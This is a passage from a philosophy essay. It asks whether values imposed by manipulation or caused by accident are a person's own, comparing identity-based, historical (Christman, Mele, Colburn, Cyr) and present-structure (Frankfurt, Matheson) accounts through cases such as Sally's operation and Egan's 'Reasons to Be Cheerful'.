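Counting the psychological links between a person's earlier and later selves may be the wrong approach. Schechtman (2001), in *Empathic access*, argues that an important relation is left out of both theories of psychological continuity and narrative theories, which explain identity through the story a person tells about her life. *Empathy with One's Past* (2011) describes this relation, empathic access, as remembering one's past from the inside with a fundamental sympathy for the states of mind one remembers. Someone with empathic access can still feel the pull of an outlook she has abandoned.

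Schechtman later developed the idea with an example from Parfit, in a paper that Beck's *Going Narrative* quotes at length. A young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia knows that he will inherit vast estates. He wants the peasants to have the land, but he fears that wealth will corrupt him. He therefore signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and tells her not to revoke it even if he asks her to. If he loses his ideals, she is to regard the man who asks as someone else.

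Schechtman adds some alternative endings. The Russian might discover that his comrades are corrupt, or that the peasants would use the wealth in a way that prolonged their subjugation. Or he might come to see his socialism as a well-meaning but naive response to real injustice. In each, he changes his mind about the land but still sympathizes with his old values and feels their force, even though other considerations outweigh them. Schechtman regards this as development. If wealth simply corrupts him, he remembers his ideals but they no longer move him, and she regards that as a loss of self.

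Sally fails this test. She remembers being kind, but she now thinks morality is a system designed by and for weaklings, and she no longer has any mercy.

The corrupted Russian also fails the empathic access test, though nobody operated on him. Schechtman counts his change as externally motivated, but it came from living with money, much as Carel and Kidd's white resident changed his values by living among his neighbours. An imposed change can also pass the test. If the psychologists had left Sally with some sympathy for her former kindness, but too little to affect anything she did, she would have empathic access to her past, and hardly anyone would think better of the operation.

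It is also doubtful that survival requires empathic access. Beck cringes at the things he did when he was sixteen. He couldn't be embarrassed by them unless he saw them as his own, yet he has no sympathy with the values behind them. *Empathy with One's Past* objects that the requirement would rule out profound personal progress through radical change. A man who has left a violent gang may be better for no longer feeling any of its appeal.

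Beck also thinks the alternative endings only illustrate Schechtman's theory and give no independent reason to believe it. In his view, survival depends on causal links, and the corrupted Russian has plenty of those to his youth. A later desire that resembled an earlier one but had no causal connection to it wouldn't count toward survival.

Oddly, if any reliable cause will do, Sally's new values link her to Chuck, because the psychologists copied them from his. There are far too few links to make her the same person as him, but this may be the most literal sense in which her values are someone else's. Natalie's new values, however, came from a storm and link her to nobody, and most people who excuse Sally would probably excuse Natalie too.

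*Personal identity and mental time travel* (Schechtman, 2024) treats strong identification with one's past and future selves as only one part of identity. This view is easier to defend, because it allows Beck to lose touch with his teenage self without being replaced. But it also means that Sally's lack of sympathy for her old values doesn't show that she has been replaced.

### If somebody new woke up

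Matheson points out that if the operation did replace Sally, this would clear her of the murder but would not discredit the values of the woman who woke up. He compares the case to one from the television series *Twin Peaks*, in which a spirit named Bob sometimes takes control of Leland's body and uses it to do monstrous things. Leland is conscious throughout and feels as though he did them himself, but he does not endorse them. Bob, not Leland, is responsible for these acts.

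If the woman who kills George is a new person, she is in Bob's position. Nobody changed her against her will, because she never had any other values. She has existed for less than a day, but she has been a moral monster for all of it, and her values may be fully her own. If she is still Sally, then the same person has held both sets of values, just as in drift, and identity can't explain why one change is less legitimate than the other. Either way, the argument doesn't discredit the values the killer acts on.

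The comparison with Bob is imperfect because he existed before he entered Leland and presumably brought his character with him, whereas the new woman has no past. Someone who thinks values need the right sort of history could accept that Bob's values are his own and deny that hers are. But that objection is to how she got her values, and it would apply equally if she were still Sally.

Most accounts of identity imply that she is still Sally. On the biological view, a person is a human animal and lasts as long as the animal does. Schechtman's more recent view, which Shoemaker and Tobia call the anthropological view, is that a person persists if enough of her biological, psychological and social features continue for other people to keep treating her as the same individual. Sally wakes up in the same body and the same house, with the same memories, and her neighbours would greet her by name.

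Matheson also describes two cases in which someone's values stay the same but, by some criterion, the person doesn't. In the first, neuroscientists keep Chuck's values and replace the rest of his mind with contents like Sally's. If his values make up 20 per cent of his psychological links, he is no longer strongly connected to the man he was the day before. By the unweighted psychological criterion, he is therefore a new person who never came to hold the values he wakes up with, so they should have no authority for him. Yet they seem as much his own as ever, and when he murders his neighbour he seems just as responsible.

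The biological view avoids this result because Chuck is still the same animal. In Matheson's other case, though, surgeons move Chuck's cerebrum, the part of the brain that carries his psychology, into a newly built body. The resulting man, Chuckie, murders a family as Chuck had planned. Chuckie is a new animal, so on the biological view he isn't Chuck and has no past, but it would be strange to excuse him for that reason.

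Matheson meant these cases as objections to the historical view, which needs an account of whose history counts as a person's own, but they are equally awkward for the argument from identity. A defender could answer both by looking at the history of the values rather than the person's identity. Chuck cultivated his cruelty, and it has the same origin whatever memories or body it ends up with. But the argument would then depend only on how the values came about, and not on identity.

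Matheson concludes that responsibility belongs to narrative selves, which are phases of a life unified by the person's own story. In Mele's version of the case, Sally gets her old values back the day after the murder. Matheson thinks one narrative self existed for the day of the murder and is responsible for killing George, while the kind woman who lived before and after is not. He suggests that we want to excuse Sally because we have the kind woman in mind.

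But the two stories may not be so separate. The morning after the operation, Sally judges that she has finally seen the light about morality, which is how many converts describe themselves. Matheson requires a person's story to fit the facts, and hers leaves out the psychologists. But if someone told her about them, she could add them to her story and continue it.

### What the earlier person loses

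Identity may still help to explain what Sally lost in the operation. She had people she cared about and things she meant to do, and by the morning nobody was left who wanted to do them. The young Russian feared this kind of loss. Parfit's emphasis on connectedness suggests that it is a matter of degree. Drift can cause such a loss too, though it gives a person time to finish some of what she started.

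Hawkins (2019), in *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change*, asks when radical change is bad for the person who undergoes it. She counts a change as radical if it alters several of a person's core values or something deeper, such as a personality trait. She assumes that the best choice for a person's well-being is the one that leads to the best future for that person, judged by what they and the world will be like then, not by what they want now.

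Hawkins gives the example of Sharon, a gifted painter with recurrent major depression. Sharon has come to see the illness as something that comes with her creativity, and is rather proud of it. A medication would end the depressions but also change her personality, and she would give up her career in art. She would find other work just as fulfilling, form the lasting relationships that her illness now prevents, and look back on the medication as an excellent choice. Hawkins thinks that taking it would be good for Sharon, even though Sharon doesn't now want to change. On this view, a change of values can be good for a person even when a drug causes it by acting directly on her brain.

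A scientist offers Chloe, whose life is going fairly well, a "magnificent alteration" that would erase all her memories, beliefs and values and give her the personality traits that most often lead to a happy life. Her future would contain more well-being than any she could have as she is. Most people, including Hawkins, feel that accepting still couldn't be the best choice for her.

Hawkins doubts the obvious explanation, that Chloe wouldn't be there to enjoy it, partly because of a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Someone captures you and tells you he will erase your mind, give you false memories, and then torture you. It seems to make sense to fear the torture as well as the erasure, which suggests you expect to be the one who feels the pain. Hawkins concludes that Chloe would survive the alteration, though people who think we are essentially psychological beings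 would disagree.

She also considers the looser sense of identity, in which someone's core values or life story make her who she is. Chloe would certainly be a new self in this sense, but Sharon might be one too, since she would care little about most of what matters to her now and would have to give up the story in which her depression is a sign of depth. Such theories don't specify how much change a self can survive, so they can't reliably distinguish the two cases.

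Hawkins's own explanation is that radical change makes life worse during the transition. A person who no longer enjoys her work or her friends has to find new ones, and this can take years. Suppose Chloe's present life is worth 10 points of well-being a year, and the alteration would give her five years at 0 points, then 12 points a year. If she has 40 years left, she would get 420 points with the alteration and 400 without it. If she has 20 years left, she would get 180 with it and 200 without it. Sharon is young and her present life is going badly, so she has more to gain and less to lose.

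This gives drift an advantage, which Hawkins doesn't discuss. Someone who changes slowly can make new friends while she still enjoys the old ones, so she may never have an empty period. The slow pill would have the same advantage, though. A brainwasher could also ease the transition by having a job and friends ready for his victim, as some cults do. She would be better off than if he had left her with nothing, but he would have no more right to change her.

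Hawkins thinks that when identity matters, it matters because other things depend on it. Shoemaker and Tobia add that different concerns may depend on different relations. A dental patient worried about the next few minutes of pain cares only about physical continuity, whereas responsibility seems to depend on some kind of psychological continuity. George's family, looking for someone to blame, and Sally's oldest friend, deciding whether to visit her in prison, could therefore reasonably disagree about whether she is still Sally.

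## The view that values are one's own if they came about in the right way

Even if Sally is still the same person after the operation, the values she woke up with might not be her own, because of how she got them. Philosophers who defend this idea usually say that she lost her autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains autonomy as governing oneself by desires and characteristics that do not simply come from outside. But as Christman (1991) points out in *Autonomy and Personal History*, nobody is self-made. Upbringing and circumstances shape everyone's values, so we need a way to tell which causes are compatible with governing oneself.

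According to the historical view, whether a person's values are her own depends partly on how she came to have them. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, sets out the usual argument, which compares two people whose present minds are the same. One developed her values in the ordinary way, while a brainwasher gave the other the same values against her will. Intuitively, only the first is autonomous. Since their present minds are the same, the difference in autonomy must come from their pasts.

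Opponents can deny any difference, as Frankfurt does, or look for one in the victim's present mind. For example, she may be unable to question values that someone else installed. Weimer replies that a brainwasher can leave his victim's ability to reflect intact and put the new values at the centre of her outlook, so that she uses them to judge everything else. Sally used her new values this way when she checked her wish to kill George against them and found that it fitted.

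Requiring a person's desires to be coherent would not help either. Christman notes that brainwashers can install a coherent set of desires, and that a person conditioned severely enough will go on developing in keeping with those desires for the rest of her life.

### Would she have resisted?

Christman (1991) sets three conditions for a person to be autonomous with respect to a desire, and he uses "desire" broadly enough to include values. First, she did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Second, her lack of resistance does not depend on anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection is, or would be, minimally rational and free of self-deception.

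Minimal rationality requires only that a person's beliefs not contradict each other in any obvious way and that her desires be transitive. If she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, for example, she must also prefer tea to water.

Sally was asleep, so we have to ask what she would have done if she had watched the psychologists at work. She would surely have fought them, and Natalie would have fled the storm. The white resident in Carel and Kidd's example may never have reviewed his changing opinion of the police, but he can still pass the test if he would not have objected on noticing the change. Few people watch their own values form, so most cases of drift have to be judged by this hypothetical part of the test.

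The test also lets the person herself set the standard for how her desires may be formed. Christman argues that for any way of forming desires, we can imagine someone who autonomously wants hers formed that way. If a woman asks a hypnotist to make her love running, she has chosen an unusual way to get something she wants, and her new love of running can be her own.

Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, objected that a good origin is not enough. In his example, Alice, an addiction specialist, carefully reflects and then makes herself a heroin addict to study the experience directly. Later she decides that the experiment is more dangerous than she had thought and that she should get rid of the craving, but she can't. Although she developed the desire autonomously, she is now its victim. Mele proposed adding the condition that she either can shed the desire or does not rationally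 judge it best to do so. He also pointed out that Christman required only her past reflection, real or hypothetical, to be rational. Christman told him privately that he wanted to require some rationality in the present too.

In his reply, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman admitted two further problems. The first is that what someone would have done if she had reflected may depend on irrelevant accidents. The second is that a person can love playing the piano but hate her crotchety teacher's methods. She may have resisted at every lesson, but it would be odd to conclude that her love of the piano isn't hers.

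Christman later changed the test, and Quante (2012) quotes the 2009 version in *Autonomous by default*. The person must be able to act on the value and reflect on it critically. If she reflected on it under various conditions, knowing how she came to have it and with nothing distorting her reflection, she must not feel alienated from it and judge that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life. The pianist passes this test easily. Quante objects that the requirement is too weak because it excludes only deep alienation, the kind that leaves someone unable to present a settled self to other people.

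A worse problem is that the test may not explain what is wrong with Sally's change. Weimer argues that a person's reaction to her own history depends on her present mind, so people with matching minds will tend to react alike. If someone told Sally about the operation the next morning, she might well be grateful. We could discount her gratitude by saying that the operation distorts her reflection, but then we would be assuming what the test was supposed to show.

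### What the psychologists went around

In *Autonomous Agents*, Mele starts from the idea of bypassing, in which a change in a person's values goes around their capacities. Weimer explains that these capacities may be quite modest, and that they include the ability to identify with a value after informed, critical reflection.

Mele's test also requires that the bypassing leave the person practically unable to shed the value. People can't usually drop a value at will, but they can often do things that would weaken it, such as moving away or seeing a therapist. Someone is practically unable to shed a value during a given period if her psychology prevents her from bringing about the conditions that would let her drop it, and those conditions won't arise on their own.

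Mele allows two exceptions. One is for people who arranged the bypassing themselves, like the woman who went to the hypnotist. The other is for people who have, or once had, attitudes that would support the new value. If a man has wished for years that he cared more about the poor, and a blow to the head makes him care, the value may be his. But a supporting attitude doesn't count if it also came from bypassing that the person didn't ask for and can't undo. Without this restriction, manipulators could make any value count as a person's own by also implanting an attitude that supports it.

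Sally fails at every step. The psychologists changed her values without using any of her capacities for reflection. She could in principle see a therapist that afternoon, but she would need a reason to go, and the psychologists erased the values that might have given her one. She did not arrange the operation. Nothing in her earlier outlook supported killing, and she acquired only that same night the contempt for morality that now supports it.

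Chuck may be just as stuck with his values as Sally is with hers. On this view, his values still count as his own because he used his own capacities to become what he is, wherever his early enjoyment of cruelty came from.

Natalie's new values fail to be her own for the same reasons as Sally's. The storm also engaged none of her capacities, and it left her equally unable to shed her new values. De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, notes that Mele means his view to cover cases without a manipulator, and rewrites Mele's condition on responsibility to refer to bypassing instead of a manipulator. By Mele's test, a new value is not alien if a manipulator gives it to someone by engaging her capacities, for instance with an argument she examines and accepts.

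Weimer found a gap in this account. Mele's finished theory leaves out the condition he had proposed for Alice, so her craving counts as autonomous under it because she brought it about by careful reflection. We can't fix this by requiring people to be able to shed all their values, because some people who can't do so still seem autonomous. When called on to renounce his reforms, Martin Luther is supposed to have said that he could do no other, and a devoted father may be unable to stop caring about his children.

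Weimer suggests that being in control of one's values depends on being able to respond to important new information. Suppose that, the night before, Luther had received good evidence that a rebellious translator had inserted the Bible passages behind his reforms. If he couldn't take this in, or couldn't change his values after accepting it, we would start to doubt that he was in control of them. An addict may have the willpower to quit, but if her craving keeps her from ever considering the danger, she is as badly off as Alice. Likewise, someone who formed her ambitions in the right way at twenty-five may have lost control of them by fifty.

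### Three ways to love jazz

On another version of the historical view, a change of values is legitimate to the extent that the person directs it herself and can slow, stop or redirect it while it is happening.

Three hypothetical people come to love jazz in different ways. Daniel falls asleep at a concert a friend took him to, but he has an inkling that he is missing something valuable. He spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts until he appreciates the music as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive persuasion and psychoactive drugs to make its members love the music. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a video platform's recommendation system supplies a stream of clips about it, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed with it.

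All three end up with the same harmless enthusiasm, so the value itself can't explain why Elsa's change seems worse than Daniel's. Daniel had a reason to listen before he could appreciate what he was listening to. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls such reasons proleptic, because they rest on a good that the person so far grasps only in part. He could also have stopped at any time. Elsa may have gone to her first meetings freely, but the cult's methods then took away her ability to stop.

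Finley's case falls between them. Nobody coerced Finley, who could have closed the app. But Finley didn't set out to learn about jazz, the company designed the system largely for profit, and such platforms can encourage compulsive viewing. On this account, legitimacy therefore comes in degrees, which seems right for Finley's case.

The ability to halt a change can't always be necessary, though. Some changes of values may be like crossing a hanging bridge, which may be safer if the person can't stop in the middle. Parenthood is an example, since a parent who notices after a month that she is becoming a different person can't call it off. But if a free choice at the start were enough, Elsa's change would be legitimate as long as she had freely signed up for the whole programme. Defenders of this version accept that it will sometimes rule out good changes. For example, it would forbid pressing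 a button that made everyone peaceful, unless people could keep control over what the button did to them.

### Sour grapes

A person can also lose control of her values without the influence of a cult, surgeon or storm. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the story to illustrate adaptive preferences, which people form unconsciously in response to the options they have. He thought these preferences undermined autonomy, but he approved of character planning, in which someone deliberately adjusts her wants to fit options she knows are limited.

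Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees with both judgements but thinks that Elster did not satisfactorily distinguish the two processes. Elster called adaptation purely causal, but character planning has causes too. He also said that adaptation happens behind the person's back, but so does becoming hungry, and the resulting desire to eat doesn't undermine anyone's autonomy.

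Elster's third suggestion was that drives shape adaptive preferences, whereas a person's preferences about her own preferences guide character planning. Colburn answers with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman in which the preference about preferences is the one we should distrust. A woman hates washing the dishes but has learned to want to be an obedient wife, and this leads her to suppress her dislike unconsciously.

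Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly, and attributes adaptive preferences to covert influence. An influence is covert if it would stop explaining a person's preference once she knew about it. The fox in the fable of the sour grapes can't think "I dislike those grapes because I can't reach them" and keep disliking them for that reason. In an example Colburn takes from Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and people in the audience start to want some. If they find out, they may give up the desire or find other reasons for it, but they can't treat the flashed frames as their reason.

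This standard doesn't require people to examine all their values. Colburn describes a gifted pianist and geneticist who goes into cancer research without consciously comparing it with a career in music. She meets the standard because she knew her alternatives and could have explained her choice if asked.

The idea of covert influence helps in judging drift because it explains how a slow change can go wrong without a manipulator. Suppose a violinist keeps failing auditions and gradually comes to regard orchestral playing as drudgery. If her contempt would disappear once she saw that failure had caused it, the contempt is a case of sour grapes. But if she can say "I couldn't get into an orchestra, so I learned to love teaching", her love of teaching may be as autonomous as any other.

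Covert influence explains Sally's case less well. The psychologists worked while she slept, but someone could tell her everything at breakfast, and she might still want to kill George because of the operation. Colburn could answer that once she knows, her desire is explained by whatever reasons she then gives, but all those reasons come from the operation too. He treats the absence of covert influence only as a necessary condition of independence, so Sally may lack independence for some other reason, in which case covert influence can't be what sour grapes and brain operations have in common.

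### Values from before anyone could choose

People acquire their first values before they can assess them. Parents, temperament and luck determine what a small child loves, and when she later learns to reflect, she relies on those values to do so. If values are suspect whenever a person's ability to reflect played no part in forming them, then all values seem to rest on suspect ones.

Defenders can reply that a process can bypass a person's capacities only if she already has them. Parents don't bypass a toddler's capacities, because she hasn't developed them yet. The psychologists did bypass Sally's, which she still had while she slept. They couldn't escape this verdict by deleting her capacities first, installing the new values and then restoring the capacities, because the deletion would itself take away the control she had.

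This spares ordinary childhoods from criticism, but it also spares some we would want to criticize. Parents in a sect might raise a daughter never to question them, without bypassing any capacity she already has. We can criticize the result by Weimer's standard, because she can't respond to new information, but that objection concerns her present mind, not how she came to have her values. De Marco and Cyr give a more extreme example, in which a goddess designs a person called Ernie from conception. A test for bypassing can't distinguish him from anyone else, because the goddess finishes her work before he has any capacities.

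Mele reduces the problem by requiring only that a person *lack* a certain kind of past, not that she have one of the right kind. He does so partly because of an imaginary being called Athena, who comes into existence with a full set of values and the ability to shed any of them. If such a being is possible, Mele thinks she might be responsible for the first thing she does. A child can also meet Mele's requirement without having chosen anything.

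He also considers whether the origin of values matters when a child is first becoming morally responsible. Mickey is a nice little boy doing what may be the first kind act for which he is responsible. Mike was a rascal until last night, when manipulators replaced his values with ones like Mickey's, and this morning he performs the same act of kindness. Michael McKenna holds that the boys' first values are a matter of pure luck either way, so it makes no difference how they acquired them. He thinks only the content of a child's first values matters, since some values are so bad that they impair moral agency.

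Mele answers by reversing the example. If manipulators gave Mickey the rascal's values overnight and he gleefully did something unkind in the morning, it would seem unfair to blame him. He had already learned a little from the consequences of his actions and changed his behaviour, so he had some control over his old values, though not enough to make him responsible for them. Without the manipulators, he would also have been unlikely to be nasty.

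If Mele is right, a child's values can be worth protecting from interference well before she is responsible for them. Few people object when parents shape a four-year-old's values all day long, but an operation that made her indifferent to her dog would be shocking.

### Snacks and other small influences

Bypassing is also common in adult life. A bad night's sleep, a smell from a bakery or a drop in blood sugar can change what someone wants without engaging her judgement. If bypassing alone made a desire alien, people would rarely act on desires of their own.

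Mele gives the example of Carl, who has committed himself to eating no snacks for six months. Every day he feels a few resistible urges of medium strength, and occasionally he gives in. Suppose that a manipulator uses subliminal messages to induce about one such urge a day, and that Carl gives in to about 5 per cent of them, which makes roughly nine snacks over the six months. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for a snack should depend on whether the urge came from the manipulator or arose in the usual way.

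De Marco explains why Mele can excuse Sally without excusing Carl. Mele's condition applies only if the person's earlier values ruled out even a desire to do what she did. It also requires that, after the change, either she can't do otherwise in Luther's sense, because her values make only one course thinkable, or the only values that would let her do otherwise came from the same change. But Carl still has his commitment, which overcomes nineteen urges out of twenty.

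De Marco also considers a man called Plum, from an example by Xiaofei Liu. A machine that nobody controls sends out random radio signals that affect Plum's mind. In one of De Marco's variations, the signals alter his values slightly throughout his life, but he can still change the resulting values and keeps control of what he does. De Marco doubts that this would free Plum from responsibility. Advertising, product design and nudges (changes in how options are presented that steer people's choices) may affect us in much the same way.

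But small influences can add up. Suppose someone slips into Sally's tea the pill that replaces one per cent of her values each day. Each dose bypasses her judgement. After a week she still has most of her kindness, and if she notices a new streak of cruelty she can see a doctor. After a hundred days, she has none of her old values left to give her a reason to object, and she is as stuck with her new ones as she was after the operation. So a slow change can fail Mele's test for autonomy, but his condition on responsibility covers only sudden and very recent changes. De Marco suggests that for cases between the extremes, responsibility could fall by degrees, depending on how far bypassing changed the person and how much it reduced her ability to do otherwise.

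### Starting out lucky

In *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*, Cyr uses the problem of first values to argue against any historical condition on responsibility. His argument starts from constitutive luck, which is luck in being the kind of person one is. Someone whose character is entirely a matter of luck can be responsible for what she does, since otherwise nobody could ever start being responsible. Cyr argues that certain victims of manipulation do not differ from her in any relevant way, so they can be responsible too.

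The second premise is the weak point. Manipulation took away values that Sally had shaped for herself and that would have prevented the killing, whereas a person with a lucky character never had such values. Mele's treatment of Mickey suggests that this loss can matter even when the person had shaped her old values only slightly.

Cyr agrees that history matters, but thinks it affects only *how* responsible a person is. He uses an older case of Mele's about two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day and enjoys it. Beth, who is equally talented, has decided after years of reflection that other things matter more. Their dean secretly has brainwashers instill Ann's values in Beth, who then stays late to review a manuscript for a journal. Cyr holds that Beth is responsible for this, but less responsible than Ann would be, because responsibility varies with control and Beth had no control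 over acquiring the values behind her choice. He compares this with stories in which we blame a villain somewhat less after learning about his past.

Cyr applies the same reasoning to sudden changes in ordinary life. Marcela Herdova argues that major changes of character are transformative experiences, and that people can't rationally choose them for the reasons that would justify the choice. She concludes that if manipulation reduces responsibility, these changes do too. Cyr accepts the parallel. Suppose a despicable man has a religious conversion and does something good because of his new values. In Cyr's view, the man deserves some credit, but significantly less than someone who had built up the same character herself.

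If Cyr is right, drift and imposed change differ only in how much control they leave a person. Slow change normally leaves more, because the person makes many choices along the way that help shape what she becomes. Someone whose values were imposed can also recover some control. Like a young child, Beth did not choose her character, but given time she can reflect on it, reshape it and perhaps endorse it. However, she would begin this reflection with the values the brainwashers gave her. A child also has to begin with whatever values she happens to have, but Beth had earlier values, and judging by those she would have rejected the new ones.

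### Drift that nobody notices

The historical view should accept ordinary drift as legitimate, but people may not notice that their values are drifting. Suppose Pettigrew's police recruit, who valued self-direction, comes to value conformity as her colleagues do, without noticing, the way people pick up an accent.

Versions of the historical view differ on whether her new values are her own. She probably fails Christman's 1991 conditions, since someone who loved self-direction would have resisted the change if she had seen it happening. She may pass Mele's test even if the imitation bypassed her judgement, as long as she keeps enough of her old values to want a transfer and ask for one. Under Colburn's standard, the answer depends on whether she would still respect conformity after discovering that she had merely picked up that respect from the people around her.

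A defender can reply that people often exercise judgement without noticing it. Carel and Kidd's resident had to interpret each incident he saw, and his opinion of the police changed in response to what they did. Colburn's geneticist never consciously compared her options either. On this reply, some drifted values would count as the person's own, but we would have to distinguish tacit judgement from mere absorption, and the two may feel the same to the person. How much of the change in adults' values comes from each is an empirical question.

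Christman's hypothetical test also leaves open when the recruit should judge the change in herself. On her first day she would object to becoming a conformist, but after five years on the force she might not. If we go by her first reaction, we have to condemn a great deal of drift that most people accept. If we wait until she is comfortable with the change, we should also wait until the morning to ask Sally, who might not object by then either.

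## The view that only the present state of the mind counts

On the present-structure view, whether values are a person's own depends only on how her mind is organised now. Harry Frankfurt held this view, so by his standard the values Sally acts on are her own, just as Chuck's are his. Defenders of this view don't have to decide, as defenders of the historical view do, whether Sally's opinion before the operation or after it should count.

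The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *State of the Art* explains the dispute by comparing two kinds of property. An object's weight depends only on its present state. But a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, and a dollar bill the government didn't issue is counterfeit, however perfect it looks. Frankfurt thinks free will and moral responsibility are like weight, while defenders of the historical view think they are like a sunburn.

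### Wanting to be moved by a desire

Frankfurt published the core of his account in 1971. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as go for a run. People also have second-order desires, which are about their first-order ones, as when someone on a sofa wishes she wanted to run. Her will is whichever first-order desire moves her to act, and a second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be her will. *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) gives the example of someone who wants both coffee and tea. She acts freely in ordering coffee if she wants her desire for coffee to move her to act and it does.

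Second-order volitions can conflict too, and adding a third level doesn't solve the problem, because volitions at that level can also conflict. In 1987 Frankfurt proposed that a person identifies with a desire if no other higher-order volition opposes it and she judges that further thought wouldn't change her mind. But an addict who has drearily given up resisting would pass this test. In 1994 Frankfurt therefore required the person to actively stand behind her desire, which she does wholeheartedly if she is undivided.

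Sally passes this test because, after thinking it over, she has no reservations about her wish to kill George and wants it to move her to act. The young Chuck fails it because torturing animals sometimes made him feel guilty or squeamish. By this standard, Sally's cruelty on its first day is more fully her own than Chuck's was before he had finished cultivating it. A desire acquired through drift can also fail the test. Through ordinary living, someone might gradually come to crave admiration but hate being ruled by the craving, in which case it would not be her own. The view therefore does distinguish between some changes, but it does so by whether they leave the person wholehearted or divided.

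Frankfurt accepted what this implied about manipulation. In 2002 he wrote that if a manipulator gives someone a new character, that person is morally responsible for what she then chooses and does. Circumstances beyond our control form all of us, he argued, and they sometimes change us radically without ending our responsibility. He thought it didn't matter whether those circumstances were natural forces or another person's designs. De Marco and Cyr call this the "hardest" position, because Frankfurt held that the origin of a choice doesn't even affect how free it is.

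The psychologists are still responsible. They destroyed what Sally cared about and brought about George's death, and more than one person can be fully responsible for the same killing. A defender of Frankfurt can say that readers who excuse Sally have noticed a real wrong and mistakenly concluded from it that her values are not fully her own. This would explain the reaction to Sally, but not the reaction to Natalie, whom nobody wronged.

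Ownership and wrongdoing are also hard to separate fully. In *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply*, Moore (2024) imagines an aspiring actress, Jenni, whom a casting agent will give a part only if she sleeps with him. While she hesitates, he slips her a pill that slightly strengthens her desire for the job, and she agrees. Moore doubts that she freely consents, though her state of mind at the time meets the usual conditions for acting freely. A defender of the view can reply that the desire is Jenni's but her consent is void because the agent drugged her. That seems right, but it makes the validity of her consent depend on how her desire came about, so history still matters to one question about legitimacy.

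History can also change how people react when there has been no operation. The philosopher Gary Watson discussed Robert Alton Harris, who callously murdered two boys. Watson then described Harris's life of abuse, youth detention and prison. He didn't suggest that this past had left Harris unable to act responsibly, but he observed that learning about it makes people ambivalent about blaming him. Frankfurt has to treat this ambivalence as pity or error, unless the past reveals some impairment that Harris still had. The case is also difficult for the historical view, since Harris's values came from years of experience.

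### Whether the rest of her mind fits

Matheson (2018), in *Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility*, agrees that only the mind's present state counts but requires more than a match between two levels of desire. In his example, Larry goes on stage at a hypnotist's show, hoping to lose his fear of clowns. The hypnotist implants a desire to rob a bank and a desire to be moved by that desire, and Larry robs the bank the next day. Larry satisfies Frankfurt's conditions, but Matheson thinks the desires aren't Larry's own.

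Matheson's condition is that a person owns a mental state if and only if it belongs to, or partly rests on, a coherent set of psychological states. The set includes her beliefs, memories and plans as well as her desires. To explain coherence, Matheson imagines an ideal narrator with access to everything in the person's mind. Her act comes from a coherent psychology if the narrator can tell an intelligible story about why she did it, how it fits the person she is now, how she believes she became that person, and where it fits into her plans. Coherence doesn't require consistency, so a man who is ambivalent about charity can own both his desire to give and his desire not to.

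The narrator can say little more about Larry than that he wanted to rob the bank and wanted to want to. Harry, by contrast, robs banks regularly. He would have left a certain bank alone, but the hypnotist makes his usual reasons for robbing banks more vivid to him, so he robs it. Matheson holds Harry responsible because the robbery fits the rest of his mind and because a motivational poster could have had the same effect.

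Sally has a killer's values and the memories of a kind woman. Matheson expects her to be horrified by this, and perhaps to suspect, correctly, that someone else's values had got into her mind. He finds it absurd that she would merely be surprised. The narrator's story about her would be incoherent, so Matheson can excuse her by looking only at her present state, and he can excuse Natalie in the same way. A person who had drifted as far would remember the stages in between, which would make her story easier to follow. Coherence therefore restores much of the ordinary contrast between drift and sudden imposition without any appeal to history.

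However, it makes the contrast depend on what the person remembers, true or false. Matheson accepts that if the psychologists had also given Sally a killer's memories, she would own her new values, though he thinks she would then probably be a different person. Deceiving her more thoroughly would therefore make the values more her own. Even a single false memory, such as one of a religious conversion, might be enough to make them hers.

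Telling Sally the truth about the operation at breakfast might work just as well, since she would then know why she had changed and the narrator could include that in the story. But it is hard to believe that knowing this would make the values hers. The pill that replaces one per cent of her values a day would also pass the test, because she would remember a hundred days of becoming crueller.

### Four thousand dead men

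Cyr defends Frankfurt's conditions using "Reasons to Be Cheerful", a science fiction story by Greg Egan. At twelve, Mark has a brain tumour that floods him with a natural opiate and makes him almost completely happy. Treatment saves his life but damages his brain, and he spends nearly two decades in constant dread and shame. A doctor then gives him a prosthetic neural network based on the brains of 4,000 dead men. He wakes up enjoying everything, and rates any piece of music at 18 out of 20 or higher.

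The doctor adds software that lets Mark adjust his own tastes. He decides to crave nothing less healthy than fruit. Later he switches off his romantic interest in people for a week, then switches it back on when a woman called Julia walks into the bookshop where he works. They start seeing each other, but when he tells her his whole story she leaves because she doesn't want a relationship with 4,000 dead men. Mark wonders whether he was the one who chose her. He ends by reflecting that his parents and millions of ancestors are in his head too, and that "everyone had to carve a life out of the same legacy".

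Cyr sides with Mark, again because everyone's first free acts come from a character they didn't choose. Mark knows where his tastes came from, unlike most victims of manipulation, but Cyr answers that ordinary people can't trace the origins of their motives either. Cyr also rejects the conclusion that nobody is free, arguing that it demands too much. A person would need control over what she was like earlier, and before that, and so on without end, which is impossible for anyone who began to exist.

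But Mark's case is a poor match for Sally's. He agreed to the operation, it relieved misery caused by brain damage, and he then set many of his tastes himself. A defender of the historical view could accept his new tastes as his own for those reasons. Someone can evidently build a life from what was implanted in him, but it doesn't follow that values imposed on an unwilling person are her own the next morning. Cyr still holds that manipulation makes a person less free, so he gives history a role that Frankfurt denied it.

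### Professor Plum's four murders

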